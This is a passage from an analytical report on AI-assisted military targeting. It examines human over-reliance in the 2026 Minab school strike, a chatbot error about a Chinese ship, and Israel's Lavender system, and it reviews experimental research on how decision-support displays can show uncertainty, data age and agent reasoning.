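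A target in the database should still have needed several approvals before it was struck. Under the usual procedure, someone nominates a target, legal advisers review it, and a commander, usually of three-star rank, approves it. A separate, optional step called target vetting checks whether the underlying intelligence is accurate. The Los Angeles Times could not establish whether Central Command vetted the target. It is not publicly known who approved the school as a target. One source told the Washington Post that the building was on the approved target list as a factory. Another knew of an arms depot in the same area but couldn't say whether planners had confused it with the school.

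Adding approvals helps only if the reviewers look at different evidence. Suppose three people each have a 70% chance of catching a wrong entry. If they check independently, only 2.7% of mistakes will get past all three (0.3³). If they all read only the same database entry, they may all miss the same mistake. A lawyer who reads "naval facility" has no reason to object, and rereading the entry for half an hour would not have revealed the school, though five minutes with a recent photograph might have.

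Counts of the dead differ. Iranian state media reported at least 175 deaths in March, and by July they reported that 168 children and 14 adults had died. Bloomberg reported more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. Airwars (2026), an independent group that records civilian harm, counted at least 157 killed and 95 wounded in an assessment it updated on 8 October.

### Human error or over-reliance on AI

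*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), published on 18 March, less than three weeks after the strike, argued that critics were wrong to blame AI. Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign told Albergotti that the base was a "deliberate" target, one that analysts choose in advance, whereas the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. They also expected that human reviewers would have checked the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Albergotti argued that AI would have been less likely to make this mistake because it can take in far more information than the current human-led system. Reuters had found the school in Iranian business listings.

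Later reporting partly supports Albergotti's argument. People entered the data, failed to correct it and approved the strike, and the wrong entry would have existed without AI. But Albergotti compared the analysts with software that could have searched for the school, not with the software Central Command was running, which, according to Bloomberg, did not flag a problem.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. This seems fair as a statement about who owned the data, but it doesn't address the charge of over-reliance, which is about what users believed the software was doing for them.

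Erfan's headline says the Pentagon blamed AI, which goes further than the article itself. The officials Bloomberg interviewed listed AI alongside old intelligence, outdated imagery and staffing cuts. A shorter summary by the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, *В США выявили цепочку ошибок, приведших к удару по школе в Иране* (2026), likewise lists excessive trust in AI as one of several causes.

The most plausible reading therefore combines the human-error and over-reliance accounts. Human error put a school on the list. Software then let staff turn a very long list into strikes within a day, and perhaps led them to believe that somebody or something had already checked it. A slower campaign might have spared the school, because analysts would have had longer to compare images. But the entry had already been wrong for about a decade, and several reviews under no such time pressure had not corrected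 it.

CNN and Bloomberg give conflicting accounts of the warnings, and the difference affects what remedy is needed. CNN's sources describe warnings that commanders chose to bypass, while Bloomberg's describe staff who were waiting for a warning that never came. Both could be true if the warnings appeared on one platform and the staff were relying on another, or if commanders waived the warnings for a whole batch of targets before most analysts saw the list. The staff in Bloomberg's account made an error of omission of the kind that automation bias produces. The commanders in CNN's account overrode a correct warning, so their error was not over-trust in a machine, and another alert would have helped only if they had treated it differently.

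### What officials have said and changed

Official information about the attack is limited. President Donald Trump at first suggested that Iran might have hit the school. A US official told NPR that the Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March, after a preliminary assessment found the United States at fault (Michigan Public, 2026). According to Airwars, the United States had still not officially admitted causing civilian harm by June, though it had said that the attack "correlated" with US strikes on a Revolutionary Guard base.

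An officer from outside Central Command submitted the investigation's findings in April, and the command has held them since. Cohen adds in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a CNN report from July, that nobody had ordered the third stage of the usual damage assessment, in which DIA analysts go through all the relevant imagery and intelligence. His sources called the omission unprecedented for a noteworthy strike and attributed it to damage control. A US official, however, told him that the independent investigation replaced the third stage and needed more time because the failures went back years.

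Cohen's sources also said that Central Command, while it was still launching strikes, let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews. If so, the people choosing the next targets could not learn from the mistake.

Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that about two dozen Democratic senators demanded the findings in July. Trump said that month that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces was "possible" but that he doubted there could be a conclusive report. In September a Pentagon spokesperson said the incident was still under investigation, although officials told Bloomberg that the full report had been nearly complete for months. Erfan writes that the United Nations considers the strike a likely war crime. This legal judgement does not establish what part AI played.

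Palantir has added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target, look for facts that would disqualify it and flag inconsistencies that people missed. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps could pick out anomalies for people to examine. The Decoder reports that the Pentagon has since announced an initiative on AI agents that moves in this direction.

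These tools could have caught the error at Minab, but only with access to the recent imagery, the public maps or the analyst's note from 2019. The entry in the target database was consistent but wrong, so software that read only that database would have missed the error. At least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the target database, according to the Los Angeles Times, so linking them may matter more than the new software.

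Jack Shanahan, a retired general, was the first director of Project Maven, the Pentagon programme after which the software is named. He puts more emphasis on people. He told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, and that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism. As early as 2017 he could barely find people to fill the posts. Reviewers who spend half an hour on each target also need to know what to look for, and the calculation of 63 people assumes that a command can find that many with this knowledge.

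Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September questioned whether human approval is enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* argues for a rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. Such a rule would not have prevented the first day's strikes at Minab, but a pause might have led someone to check how old the remaining entries were.

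### A false report about a Chinese ship

The wrong information at Minab was years old and came from people, but in another incident this year a chatbot produced it. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) relays a CNN report of 18 September, based on four anonymous sources. An intelligence report indicated that a Chinese vessel in the Middle East was carrying components related to nuclear weapons, and US forces prepared to intercept it. Officials then determined that a chatbot used by an analyst had misidentified the material, and called off the operation before anyone boarded the ship.

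One source said the intelligence report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war", though the second remark is one person's opinion of what might have followed. CNN did not specify what the ship was really carrying or where it was going, and Central Command did not immediately respond to questions. The published account also omits which chatbot the analyst used, what the analyst asked it, and how officials found the mistake.

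That last gap is the most frustrating, because human review worked here, if only just. A second analyst may have routinely checked the original documents, or somebody may have happened to know the material. A command could require such a check in its procedures, but it could not count on somebody knowing the material. Before anyone caught the error, the chatbot's answer had become an intelligence report and forces were preparing to board. The report's readers may not have known that a chatbot had identified the cargo. Nobody can estimate from this case how often reviewers miss such errors, since the missed ones may never come to light.

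### Lavender and the twenty-second check

The best-known allegation of human review in name only concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that rated how likely people in Gaza were to be militants. The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described it in April 2024 in *+972 Magazine* and its Hebrew partner, *Local Call*, based on interviews with six intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the war's first weeks.

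According to these officers, the army approved the use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, after staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred names and found the system right in about 90% of cases. From then on, officers did not have to examine the raw intelligence behind each name. One said he usually spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. The armed groups had few women members, so a woman's name was a sign of a mistake.

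Checking only that the target is male will not reveal that the system has confused a militant with another man of the same name, or marked a policeman or a male aid worker as a fighter. If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were on it wrongly. But an officer told Abraham that the army accepted lower ratings on days with too few targets, which would tend to raise the share of errors.

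The Israeli army rejected the account and said that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people whom soldiers may attack. It also said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions.

Part of this reply is compatible with the allegation. A rule can require an independent examination while the officer on duty spends 20 seconds on it, and software that cross-references sources can still produce a rating that people treat as a verdict. The two sides directly contradict each other on whether officers in practice used the output as a list of targets. The accounts of six anonymous officers are substantial evidence that some units did, but they cannot show how common it was. Logs of how long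 analysts spent on each name would help settle this, but the army has not published them.

One of the officers defended the system, telling the *Guardian* that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. The research on formulas and experts gives this some support, since a formula is at least consistent. But that research does not make a 10% error rate acceptable when each error may kill a man and his family at home. The error rate of Israeli analysts working without Lavender is also unknown, so it is not possible to say whether the system made targeting more or less accurate.

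There was probably enough time for longer checks. Checking 37,000 names for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours, while 30 minutes each would take 18,500. Fifty analysts working eight-hour days could finish the longer check in about 46 days. In a war that lasted many months, whether that is feasible depends on how many people an army assigns and how fast it wants to strike.

### Whether AI has reduced civilian harm

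Supporters of military AI argue that better information will mean fewer wrong strikes. Albergotti compares military AI to self-driving cars, which still have terrible accidents but, he writes, have far fewer fatal ones than human drivers. Safer cars do not usually lead people to drive much more, but automation increases the number of strikes an army can carry out, which Albergotti recognizes as a weakness in the comparison.

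*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study published by Airwars in November with the news site The Intercept, is one of the few attempts to test the claim against a real campaign. It looks at Somalia, where the US military introduced Maven's image-recognition software in December 2017, according to the journalist Katrina Manson's book on the project. The software was an early tool for detecting people and vehicles in video, trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country, and was much narrower than today's Maven Smart System.

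Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) compares the two years before Maven arrived with the two years after. It uses Airwars' record of alleged US strikes in Somalia since 2007, which includes a minimum number of civilian deaths for each strike. The paper gives the main figures, from which readers can calculate deaths per strike.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
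|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate per strike accounts for the other 19. The rise in the share of harmful strikes may also be due to chance. If the fractions stand for 9 of 64 strikes and 32 of 153, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time.

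In 2017, before Maven arrived, Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, commanders there had needed near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Looser rules could by themselves explain both more strikes and more harm per strike. The comparison cannot separate their effect from Maven's, and the "before" period covers both the strict and the loose rules. Local reporting may also have improved or worsened over the four years, which would alter the count without any change in the strikes.

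The evidence is also limited because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Maven may have played no part in some of the 153. The Intercept acknowledges that other factors contributed, and it calls establishing AI's role across a large enough sample "nigh impossible".

The study is therefore weak evidence that Maven caused civilian deaths. It is better evidence against the simple claim that Maven made the campaign safer overall, because that should have shown in the total number of deaths. Defenders of Maven can reply that deaths would have risen further without it, and the data do not rule that out. But even if Maven had halved the deaths per strike, 2.4 times as many strikes would have raised the total by about 20%.

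A correct detection can still contribute to harm, as in one case Shabibi describes. During the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven picked out a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A farm worker named Barakat, who said friends were driving him home from an olive press, lost his right arm, and two of his friends died. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review.

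If Barakat's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle. People had to decide who was inside and whether they were a threat during a raid, while their other sensors were mostly trained on al-Baghdadi's compound. Software that finds more vehicles gives a commander more of these decisions to make. It would reduce harm only if it also helped the commander make them, for instance by showing where a vehicle had come from.

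## Displaying uncertainty and sources

A planner can judge a number better when the display also shows its range, its age, its origin and what would change it. In the earlier supply example, an artillery battery had 400 rounds at 6 a.m., fired 30 an hour and wanted to keep 100 in reserve, so a display might read "reserve reached at 4 p.m." If the battery could plausibly fire anything from 25 to 40 rounds an hour, it could reach its reserve at any time between 1.30 p.m. and 6 p.m. The count of 400 may also be hours old, or a program's estimate. The convoy is due at 2 p.m., so the planner also needs to know that the battery will reach its reserve before the convoy arrives if it fires more than 37.5 rounds an hour.

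### Situation awareness and ecological interface design

Many displays of this kind draw on the theory of situation awareness set out in 1995 by the American engineer Mica Endsley, who distinguished three levels: perceiving the relevant things, understanding what they mean for one's goals, and projecting what they will do next. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence research agency, repeats Endsley's example of a fighter pilot who sees three enemy aircraft, infers their purpose from their spacing and location, and then estimates how likely they are to attack. For the battery, the first level is the count of 400 rounds, the second is the fact that these may not last until the convoy comes, and the third is the time at which the guns run short. An error in the count carries into the other two levels, which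 is a good reason to show the count's age and origin.

Endsley's theory helps a designer list what people need to know, but helps less with how to display it. Ecological interface design, which Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed around 1990 for industrial plants, addresses the display. Its main idea is to show the constraints on the work so that people can see relationships they would otherwise have to calculate. For the battery, a designer could plot the remaining rounds as a line sloping down through the day, with a horizontal line for the reserve and a vertical one for the convoy's arrival. Faster firing makes the slope steeper, and the planner can see whether the line will reach the reserve before the convoy arrives. The plot stays useful in situations the designer did not foresee, because the arithmetic of rounds and hours still holds. Enemy intentions cannot be calculated this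 way, so the approach suits supply and movement better than forecasts of what an opponent will do.

### Six ways of showing a range

Suppose simulations predict the convoy will arrive at about 2 p.m., and arriving after 4 p.m. would be too late. A display could present this forecast in several ways.

| Display | What the planner sees | Misreading it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | "85% likely to arrive in time" | A lower score means the forecast is wrong |
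| Interval | "90% likely between 1 and 5 p.m." | The two ends are firm limits |
| Frequency | "Late in 3 of 20 simulated runs" | The runs are records of real convoys |
| Quantile dotplot | Twenty dots above a time axis, three of them after 4 p.m. | Each dot is a truck |
| Animated outcomes | A marker that jumps to a new arrival time every half-second | The last or most alarming frame is the forecast |
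| Forecast cone | A band on the map that widens ahead of the convoy | The convoy is spreading out, or places outside the band are safe |

Single confidence scores have a mixed record. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports an experiment in which 131 students each chose between two uninhabited vehicles for 200 missions. A program recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. About half the students saw whether the program was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and had learned that these labels meant 90% and 60%. They rejected more bad advice when confidence was lower, but they also rejected more good advice, and overall they did no better than students who saw no labels.

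Advice that is right 60% of the time is still worth following if the user has nothing else to go on. For example, a program might be right 90% of the time when its confidence is high and 60% when it is low. In a two-way choice where both labels appear equally often, rejecting all the low-confidence advice would lower the user's accuracy from 75% to 65%. In a 2006 experiment by John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter, confidence information made pilots dealing with ice on an aircraft less prone to automation bias. However, the program in that experiment was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high and only 25% when it was low. If both levels were equally common, rejecting all the low-confidence advice would raise accuracy from 57% to 82%. A low confidence score by itself is most useful when it is low enough to reverse the decision. Otherwise the user needs some way to find out which of the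 doubtful recommendations are wrong.

Megan Bartlett and Jason McCarley asked people to judge, with a program's help, whether a picture contained more blue or more orange dots. They found no benefit from giving the program's certainty as a rating, a percentage or odds such as 39 to 1. In other experiments, alarms with an intermediate grade, such as "potentially too high", have worked better than plain on-off alarms. People in those experiments had a second task to do at the same time, so they may have had less chance to check for themselves and more need of the grade. A busy headquarters is probably more like that situation than the dot task.

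Intervals help people notice that some forecasts are less certain than others. Sonia Savelli and Susan Joslyn showed this with temperature forecasts in 2013. But when they drew the interval as a graphic, some readers mistook its ends for the daytime high and the night-time low. A planner might likewise read the interval "1 to 5 p.m." as a delivery schedule.

A quantile dotplot divides a forecast into equally likely slices and draws one dot for each, so people can count chances instead of estimating areas. Michael Fernandes and colleagues tested it in 2018 by paying people according to how well they decided when to leave for a bus. With 50 dots, people earned 97% of the best possible expected payoff, five percentage points more than people who saw only a predicted arrival time. The bus task resembles the convoy problem because both involve weighing waiting against arriving too late.

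Jessica Hullman, Paul Resnick and Eytan Adar found in 2015 that people who watched an animation of possible outcomes were much better at comparing two or three uncertain quantities than people who saw error bars. Animation made little difference for most questions about a single quantity. A military staff could therefore use it to compare the likely losses of two plans, if it has time to watch enough frames.

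In hurricane forecasts, the width of the cone shows uncertainty about the storm's path. In a 2016 study, Ian Ruginski and colleagues asked people to judge the damage a storm would do to an oil rig, and those who saw a cone tended to believe that the storm itself was growing. Drawing many possible tracks reduces this error but can cause another, because people become more worried if one of the lines happens to cross the place they care about. On a military map, a cone ahead of an enemy column could make people think the column will grow as it advances.

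Most of these experiments tested members of the public with civilian forecasts. Trained planners may make fewer of these mistakes, though the doctors in the next example made mistakes despite their training.

### What "90% detection" leaves out

Suppose a radar picks up 10,000 contacts, of which 100 are real threats. A detector catches 90% of the threats and raises a false alarm for 5% of the other contacts.

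| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real threats | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Everything else | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flagged contacts, or about 15%, are threats. As with the launcher detector, "90% detection" is the share of threats that are flagged (the first row of the table), but an officer looking at an alert needs to know the share of flagged contacts that are threats (the first column). Confusing the two here makes an alert seem about six times as reliable as it is.

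A display could show the right figure as 13 small symbols with two of them filled in, next to the words "about 2 in 13 alerts like this are real threats". It should also show the assumption behind the figure, that one contact in a hundred is a threat. If the enemy attacks and the proportion rises to one in ten, the same detector will flag 900 threats and 450 other contacts, and two alerts in three will be real. An officer who could change the assumption on screen would see this immediately. The display could also show the effect of checking alerts with a second sensor. If that sensor had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would confirm 81 of the 90 threats and about 25 of the 495 false alarms, so 77% of the contacts flagged by both sensors would be real. If both sensors made the same mistakes, the figure would stay at 15%.

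Counts are easier to reason with than percentages. In 1998 Ulrich Hoffrage and Gerd Gigerenzer gave four diagnostic problems to 48 doctors, who had an average of 14 years' experience. The doctors reached the right answer in 10% of cases when they were given percentages and in 46% when they were given counts. A 2017 meta-analysis by Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs also found an improvement, from about 4% to 24%. Most people still get the answer wrong with counts, so the software should do the division and present the result.

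### Experiments on showing an agent's plan, reasoning and uncertainty

Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory adapted Endsley's three levels to software agents, programs that recommend or carry out plans. In their 2014 model of agent transparency, the first level is the agent's plan, the second is its reasoning, and the third is what it expects to happen, including its uncertainty.

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) reports a test of the model on college students who directed several unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended one plan and offered an alternative. The alternative was better in three missions out of eight, because of outside information such as an intelligence report or the commander's intent. In one block of missions the students saw only the plan, in another they saw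 the plan with reasons, and in a third they also saw statements such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed". The results in the first two columns of figures below come from Bhaskara. The last column combines them in the ratio of five right recommendations to three wrong ones.

| What the screen showed | Accepted right advice | Rejected wrong advice | Right decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
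| Plan | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plan and reasoning | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Plan, reasoning and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

Workload and response time did not rise. Reasoning helped whether the advice was right or wrong, while the statement of uncertainty helped almost entirely when the advice was wrong.

These gains are impressive, but the agent was right only 62.5% of the time, so the students had many errors to correct, and they had the information to do so. If they had kept the rates in the bottom row with an agent that was right 95% of the time, they would have been right about 89% of the time, which is worse than following its advice in every case. Everything the display showed about the agent's reasoning was also true, which an operational system can't guarantee.

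Later experiments agree more about workload than about uncertainty. Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2017), in *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming*, warn that showing uncertainty may make a system seem less usable and trustworthy. In a replication that separated uncertainty from other predictions, Stowers's team again found that people performed best with everything on screen. Their workload did not increase, but they took longer to decide. Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen (2017), in *Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member*, studied a simulated robot that carries supplies for soldiers. According to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), people understood and predicted the robot best when they saw its reasons and expected outcomes, and adding its uncertainty did not help further.

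*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* also compared a sparse display with a detailed one, in an experiment with 131 students. The students were faster and more accurate with the detailed display, but only because they accepted more good advice. They were no better at rejecting bad advice, even though the display contained the evidence they needed. For example, if the program had overlooked rain on a vehicle's route, the rain symbol was missing from its graph. Perhaps few students checked for missing symbols. Mercado's students were shown a sentence identifying the source of the agent's uncertainty, which gave them something definite to check. This explanation is a guess, because the two experiments also differed in other ways. If it is right, a message such as "effect of fog unknown" would be more useful than "somewhat confident".

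Recommendations can make people check the rest of the screen less carefully. In a similar vehicle task, described in *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025), recommendations made decisions faster and more accurate but left people less able to tell whether the system's information was correct. Extra information improved the choice of vehicle only when it came with a recommendation. *The benefits of automation transparency* (2025) found that detailed displays improved accuracy only for people with better control of their attention, so such displays may help an exhausted watch officer less than a student in a laboratory.

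Rajabiyazdi's meta-analysis of ten studies could not establish that transparency improves performance on average. Transparency may still have an effect, since the studies changed different things on different displays. This uncertainty is a reason to test a particular screen before an army buys it.

### Map overlays and chat interfaces

Liu, Suma Rosenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?*, found that, contrary to their expectation, people judged AI advice less well when information was placed directly onto the scene than when it was on a separate map. Their 32 participants wore a headset in a two-floor building and had 20 seconds to choose the coffee machine that would serve them soonest, given the walking distance and the queue. In some trials the headset showed a flat map, and in others it showed the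 machines and queues at their real positions, as though the walls were transparent. An AI suggested the best machine in five of the eight trials.

The median participant with AI advice scored 0.88 using the flat map and 0.70 using the overlay, on a scale where the best choice scored 1 and the worst 0. The AI's suggestions alone would have scored 0.75. Scores were lower with the overlay partly because a machine just behind a wall looked close even when the route to it was long, and because overlapping figures made the queues hard to count. Participants were equally confident with both displays.

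Liu and colleagues attribute the poor results mainly to over-reliance, but their figures suggest that people using the overlay were generally worse at telling good suggestions from bad. They followed about 47% of the poor suggestions, compared with 24% on the flat map, and rejected about 33% of the best ones, compared with 17%. They were, however, better at pointing to where their chosen machine actually was, which would matter to a soldier who has to walk there. The experiment supports using the flat map for choosing among targets or routes, though it involved only students and young adults in one building.

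Chat interfaces raise a different problem because they present information one answer at a time. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) gave 134 managers from manufacturing and related industries three increasingly complex tasks. The managers used either a dashboard or a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o, now an old model, and both tools drew on the same factory data.

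| Task | Accuracy with chat | Accuracy with dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest | 93% | 86% |
| Middle | 87% | 83% |
| Hardest | 47% | 50% |

Chat had a clear advantage only in the simplest task, and the small difference in the hardest could be due to chance. Managers found chat less demanding overall, but that benefit also shrank as the tasks became harder. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, so practice or tiredness may have affected the pattern. The pattern is still plausible, because someone comparing six indicators on a dashboard can see them together, whereas someone using chat must remember earlier answers or scroll back to them. Managers were no more willing to base a decision solely on the chatbot than on the dashboard.

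A logistics officer who wants to know one battery's stock could reasonably ask a chatbot. To compare three supply plans, the officer would probably do better with a table or map that stays on screen. A good system would link each chat answer to the entry it came from.

### Data age, conflicting sources and gaps

Provenance is the record of where information came from, how old it is and what was done to it. An Army experiment found that showing a report's age, perhaps the simplest way to display provenance, can backfire. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) had people guide a convoy of three vehicles while an agent suggested route changes. One group saw only the suggestion, a second also saw a reason, such as dense fog, and a third saw the reason and the age of the report, such as one hour.

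People who saw the agent's reason for a suggestion accepted fewer bad suggestions than people who saw no reason. Adding the age of the information cancelled that benefit, and people reported more trust in the agent while performing worse. An hour-old fog report is hard to interpret because the fog may have lifted or thickened since. These participants also knew nothing about the alternative route. In a second experiment, where participants had information about both routes, the agent's reasons had little effect on average, and results depended more on the individual.

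It may be better to show how much could have changed since information was collected than to leave out its age. The outdated entry for the school at Minab shows the risk of leaving it out. If soldiers counted a battery's ammunition six hours ago and the guns fire 30 rounds an hour, the display can show "up to 180 fewer by now". If a drone saw a launcher 20 minutes ago and the launcher can drive at 30 kilometres an hour, the map can show a circle with a radius of 10 kilometres. The circle needs a label, or people may misread it as they misread the hurricane cone. For a building, the relevant date is when someone last checked its use, which may be years before the latest edit to its record.

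When sources conflict, an average can be worse than either of them. Suppose a battery reports 400 rounds at 6 a.m., but the depot's records indicate 250. The battery would reach its reserve at 4 p.m. if the first figure is right and at 11 a.m. if the second is. The average gives 1.30 p.m., which neither source supports. If the display shows both times and their sources, the planner can see that the 2 p.m. convoy would be either two hours early or three hours late, and that it is worth phoning the battery to check. When two reports agree, the display should show whether they rely on the same source, such as a single drone video.

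Displays should mark missing data explicitly. If four batteries report a total of 1,600 rounds and a fifth does not report, "1,600, one battery not reporting" gives the planner more information than an estimated total of 2,000. Leaving a blank is risky because planners may overlook it, just as the students failed to act on a missing rain symbol.

### Design principles

A screen that showed all of this for every number would be unreadable. Designers could show the range and the most important doubt beside the recommendation and put the full record one click away. In the table, "well supported" means that several experiments support the principle, and "plausible" means that it is based on one experiment or on reasoning from a related result.

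| Principle | Result behind it | Support |
|---|---|---|
| State how many alerts of this kind are real, as a count | Doctors solved 46% of problems with counts and 10% with probabilities | Well supported, mostly outside the military |
| Show the reasoning with the recommendation | People accepted more good advice in both vehicle experiments, without extra workload | Well supported for accepting good advice, less so for rejecting bad advice |
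| Mark the deadline on a dotplot of possible times | Bus passengers earned 97% of the best possible payoff | Plausible for supply planning |
| Name the particular thing the software doesn't know | Rejection of wrong advice rose from 67% to 81% in the study by Mercado and colleagues | Plausible, since other studies found no gain from showing uncertainty |
| Convert a report's age into its likely effect | A bare age cancelled the benefit of giving a reason in the study by Wright and colleagues | Plausible |
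| Show conflicting figures separately and label gaps | An average can match neither source, and students missed errors that appeared only as absent symbols | Plausible |
| Use a flat map for choosing a place | Scores were 0.88 with the map and 0.70 with the overlay | Plausible |
| Use chat to look up facts and a lasting display to compare options | Chat's advantage disappeared in the hardest factory task | Plausible |

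## Prompts and procedures that keep the user judging

People don't always look at the evidence on a screen, as the students who overlooked a missing rain symbol showed. Designers can also change when advice appears, what form it takes and what the user must do before accepting it. Cognitive forcing designs make users do some of their own thinking before or while they see the machine's answer. The idea comes from medicine, where a checklist or a "diagnostic time-out" interrupts a doctor who may have settled on a diagnosis too quickly.

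### Answering first, waiting or asking for advice

The best-known experiment on cognitive forcing with AI is now dated, since it used a simulated AI and came before chatbots were common. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 online workers photographs of meals and asked them to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it. The AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the questions. Some people saw its advice and an explanation immediately. Others had one of three forcing designs: they answered first and could then revise, they waited 30 seconds for the advice, or they had to click a button to see it. The table gives the results for picking the ingredient.

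| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The three forcing designs did about equally well. They more than tripled the share of the AI's errors that people corrected, although people with no AI still did much better on those questions. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The figures imply that accuracy on the questions the AI got right fell from about 72% to 67%, which offset most of the gain. The designs may still suit a headquarters where following a wrong recommendation to strike is much worse than rejecting a right one.

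Buçinca and colleagues also report that users disliked the designs that helped most. Their evidence is mainly a correlation: people who liked and trusted their version more did worse when the AI was wrong. Average ratings for liking were 3.62 out of 5 for the forcing designs and 3.78 for immediate advice, a difference that could be due to chance, though users did find the forcing designs more complex. An army that chose its software by officers' preferences could still end up with the less safe version.

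Cognitive forcing doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The designs failed particularly with people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

Under time pressure, having people answer before they see the AI's advice may only replace one mistake with another. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of emergency medicine, describes two earlier experiments. In one, people saw the AI's prediction first, and those with less time adjusted less away from wrong predictions. In the other, people answered first, and those with less time stuck more closely to their own answers. An officer who must answer first during an attack may therefore give the AI too little weight (algorithm aversion) instead of too much (automation bias). In a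 third experiment, on choosing medicines under time pressure, people who saw the advice first were faster than those who saw it afterwards, and about as accurate. None of the three experiments tested experts.

Having users answer before they see the AI's output also does little when both make the same mistake. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, notes that people can become complacent when the AI's second opinion matches their own. If an analyst and a detector both mistake a decoy for a launcher, the detector's result will reinforce the analyst's error.

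### Explanations and the cost of checking

Many experiments have found that people follow wrong advice just as often when it comes with an explanation as when it doesn't. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suggested that people didn't use those explanations to check the advice because reading them took about as much effort as doing the task. In their maze experiments, a simulated AI named one of four exits and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw its proposed route drawn on the maze, and when the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

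The drawn route reduced how often people followed wrong advice only in the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, because looking for a place where a line crosses a wall is much easier than solving a maze of that size. It didn't help in small and medium mazes. The same route written out as a list of turns was no better than no explanation. When the software coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall, nobody followed wrong advice, though only 15 people saw that version.

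A supply route drawn on a map, with the date of the latest image beside each bridge, would be similarly easy to check, unlike three paragraphs on why the route is best. The maze explanations always exposed the error, but the map might not. If the data store wrongly lists a collapsed bridge as standing, the drawn route will look fine unless the officer notices the old date.

More recent work suggests that no single form of support is best. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (April 2026), Cohen, Feng and colleagues tested several forms on two kinds of problem. In one study, 27 people solved visual pattern puzzles in three steps. They got 37% right alone, 50% after seeing the AI's answer and 49% after also seeing its explanation. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation. In a larger study with the same kind of puzzle, explanations, heatmaps and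 probabilities all worked about as well as the answer alone.

The result was very different for verbal logic questions from a law school entrance test. The AI answered 60% of them correctly in every group.

| What people saw with the AI's answer | Right answers | AI errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 48.5% | 27.5% |
| Probability of each option | 47.0% | 35.0% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 55.5% | 36.2% |
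| Explanation by a language model | 72.5% | 47.5% |

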